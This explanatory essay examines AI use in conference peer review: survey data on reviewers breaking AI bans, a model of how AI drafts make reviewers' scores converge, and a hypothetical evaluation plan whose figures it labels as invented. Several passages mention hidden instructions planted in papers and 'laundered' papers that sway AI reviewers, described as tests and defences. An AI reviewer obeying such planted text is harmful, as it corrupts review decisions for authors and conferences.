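Bans reduce AI use without ending it. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of ICML reviewers admitted breaking the ban. The organisers had already used hidden instructions to catch some violators, and they excluded those reviewers from the survey. Many who admitted breaking the ban blamed their workload or were unsure what counted as acceptable. Others may have broken it without admitting it, and most of the people invited did not respond. The figure also includes people who only used AI to polish their wording, so it is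 not the share who let a model judge the paper.

Area chairs also use AI at the next stage. Of the 160 ICML area chairs who responded, 75 had used a model in that role, for which they had received no specific guidance. Nearly half of those who described their use had asked a model to combine the reviewers' opinions. Even when all four reviewers of a paper are people, the area chair can therefore still depend on a model's summary of their disagreements.

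### How an AI draft can make reviewers agree

Reviewers don't have to copy an AI review to lose some of their independence. Suppose four people read the same AI draft before choosing their scores, and each moves part of the way towards its score:

final score = (1 − *w*) × own score + *w* × AI score

Here *w* is the weight they give the AI. The AI's error then becomes part of all four scores, so averaging can't remove it. The table uses the same invented error sizes as the earlier panel example.

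| Weight on the AI draft | Correlation between two reviewers | Correlation of the four-person average with quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| 1/3 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| 1/2 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 4/5 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Some reliance on the draft makes the average more accurate, because the AI's score in this example contains useful information. But as reliance increases, agreement keeps rising even after accuracy starts to fall, and an area chair would see only the agreement. Reviewers who give the AI four fifths of the weight agree almost perfectly but judge papers less accurately than if they had never seen the draft.

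Researchers have found that AI assistance can bias people's judgements in other kinds of work, but there is little direct evidence from peer review. Some ICML reviewers said a model had influenced their judgement, and one said it had sometimes changed their final verdict. Russo Latona and colleagues reported in a 2025 study, listed in *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), that AI-assisted reviews raised papers' scores and acceptance rates.

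ICML's data show no sign that reviewers' scores converged under the permissive policy. If reviewers of the same paper had agreed more, the papers' average scores should have varied more, because less of their disagreement would have averaged out. The standard deviation of those averages was slightly smaller (0.72, compared with 0.74 under the ban). However, the permissive policy did not allow reviewers to ask an AI for a draft, and convergence could be hidden if reviewers also used a narrower range of scores.

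NeurIPS 2026 designed a more direct test. For each paper, it planned to randomly assign participating reviewers to work without AI, with an open-ended AI assistant, or with one that gives more structured guidance. The organisers would log all conversations with the assistant, and area chairs would rate the reviews without knowing which group the reviewer was in. NeurIPS does not appear to have released results by early December 2026. The most useful results for this question would be whether reviewers' scores were more alike with AI and whether their criticisms were correct, since area chairs may give longer reviews higher ratings.

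In the meantime, a conference can easily protect reviewers' independence by having them submit their scores before they see an AI review. It should keep these first scores to measure how much the AI review changed reviewers' minds. This works only for the official AI review, because nobody can stop a reviewer from privately asking a model first.

### The arguments for and against wider use

Baumann and colleagues argue in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that current AI systems should not write reviews. They say any automated system must preserve the diversity of expert feedback and must not let authors raise their scores by trivial means without improving the science. They conclude from their work on the similarity of AI reviews and on paper laundering that current systems fail both conditions. Even if a system met both, it would still be unclear who is accountable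 when a review goes wrong, how to check that automation improves outcomes, and how much human oversight to give up for speed.

These conditions count most heavily against replacing reviewers. Adding an AI review preserves the human opinions, provided that reviewers form their own first. If the AI review has no score, as at AAAI-26, authors also have less to gain from laundering, although a rewritten paper might still attract milder criticism. Jessica objects to the second condition because authors can game any automated policy that directs reviewers' attention. She wants developers to state their assumptions openly instead, so that researchers can debate which incentives they are willing to accept. Her approach seems right for low-stakes checks. But if an AI has a vote, it still matters how easily authors can game it, and Baumann and colleagues ask only that gaming it not be trivial.

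One argument for wider use is the quality of AI reviews. King and Worthington, whose AI reviews beat those of well-paid specialists, see potential for faster publication, fewer adversarial exchanges and a better experience for everyone involved, but also acknowledge "concerning downsides". Biswas and colleagues conclude from AAAI-26 that AI reviews can already help peer review, but that more study is needed on how best to combine them with human reviews. Neither group has shown that a panel makes better decisions when an AI replaces a person.

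Supporters can fairly reply that human review has never passed such a test either. Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that AI should be compared with the documented performance of existing peer review, not an ideal version of it. They recommend limited trials with explicit measures of success. This comparison favors AI most where human review is weakest. A journal that can find only one reluctant reviewer for a paper would lose less by relying on AI than a conference that can find four specialists.

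Researchers are divided over AI-generated reviews. In the ICML survey, 53.9% of respondents supported some trial of labelled AI reviews alongside human ones, 29.9% opposed any use of fully automated reviews, and the rest were unsure. But in an earlier survey that Baumann and colleagues cite, 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI-generated reviews.

There is even less evidence for letting AI decide. On December 5, 2026, Newsroom America carried a report that nine AI systems had read reviews written by other AI systems and unanimously recommended accepting a paper that a conference had rejected. This is a single paper, and the conference may have been wrong. But if the nine relied on the same reviews, their agreement adds little to the reviews themselves.

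### A worked decision for one conference

A hypothetical conference has 2,000 submissions, four human reviewers per paper and room for a quarter of the papers. Its chairs are considering whether to add a labelled AI review without a score to each paper or replace the fourth reviewer with an AI. The second plan would save 2,000 human reviews.

They first fix the model version, prompt and tools, then run the system on 100 current submissions whose authors consent. No one involved in the decisions sees the AI reviews. AAAI-26 prepared similarly. Its tests included repeated runs, specially written papers with errors, and papers containing adversarial text, according to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025).

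The chairs set their thresholds before seeing any results, so they can't adjust them to suit the outcome. The thresholds below are judgement calls, and all the results are invented.

| Test | Enough to add a review | Rules out replacing a person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists rate AI and human criticisms without knowing the source | At least 80% correct, and a fifth both important and new | Far fewer correct criticisms than humans in any major subfield | 84% correct (humans 87%), 24% important and new, but only 68% correct on theory papers (humans 86%) |
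| One serious error planted in each paper | Catches at least as many as one human reviewer | Misses a type of error that humans catch | Catches 45% (humans 27%), but almost none in figures |
| Three runs on each paper | Most important criticisms recur | A rerun often reverses the recommendation | 70% of criticisms recur, and 8% of recommendations change |
| Laundered papers and hidden instructions | Screening removes hidden text, and serious criticisms survive rewriting | Rewriting raises the score without better science | Serious criticisms survive, but scores rise by 0.4 points |

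The first test takes by far the most work. With three AI and three human criticisms per paper and two specialists rating each, it requires 1,200 ratings. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study took about ten minutes per criticism, so the ratings would take about 200 hours of specialists' time. At AAAI-26 prices, the AI reviews for the whole conference would cost less than $2,000. Checking the AI would therefore take more resources than running it, and the chairs would need to repeat at least part of the checking for each new model version.

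Adding an AI review is reasonable given these results, because it would raise valid points that the human reviewers had missed, and people would remain on every panel to reject its mistakes. The chairs should leave theory papers out until the system improves, and tell reviewers not to rely on it to check figures. If only 5% of its criticisms had been important and new, the extra reading would not have been worthwhile, even if every criticism had been correct and had recurred on every run.

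The next step is a live trial in which a random half of the papers receive the AI review. Reviewers of these papers submit their scores, read the AI review and then revise their scores before any discussion. A second committee reviews 200 of these papers without the AI review. The chairs compare the first committee's original and revised scores with the second committee's average score.

If the correlation between two reviewers' scores on the first committee rises from 0.26 to 0.30, and the correlation between the two committees rises from 0.58 to 0.59, these results give the chairs no reason to stop showing reviewers the AI review. If the correlation between reviewers instead jumps to 0.50 while the correlation between committees stays at 0.58, the reviewers are probably adopting the AI's opinions without learning much about the papers. The chairs should then show the AI review only to authors,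 or to area chairs after the human discussion.

Three of the four tests in the table rule out replacing a human reviewer with an AI. Theory papers would lose a competent reviewer, all the reviewers might miss certain errors in figures, and authors could raise one of their four scores by laundering. Averaging the results over all papers would have hidden the problem with theory papers, so the chairs need results for each subfield.

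Even a system that passed all four tests would need a larger trial before it replaced a human reviewer. If a single human reviewer has a reliability of 0.26, dropping from four reviewers to three lowers the correlation with a second committee from about 0.58 to 0.55. The AI would only have to make up that small loss, which is a fair argument for replacement. With 200 papers, though, each correlation is uncertain by about 0.09 either way. Comparing both panels on the same papers reduces the uncertainty, but the chairs could still easily miss a loss of 0.03, so finding no significant difference would not show that the AI was an adequate substitute.

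Scores also can't show which criticisms authors would lose. The chairs should have specialists identify the important points that only the fourth reviewer made, then check how many the AI also made. If a fifth of this conference's human reviews are secretly AI-written, as the ICLR estimate suggests, its panels already average only about 3.2 human-written reviews. Replacing the fourth reviewer with an AI would reduce that to about 2.4.
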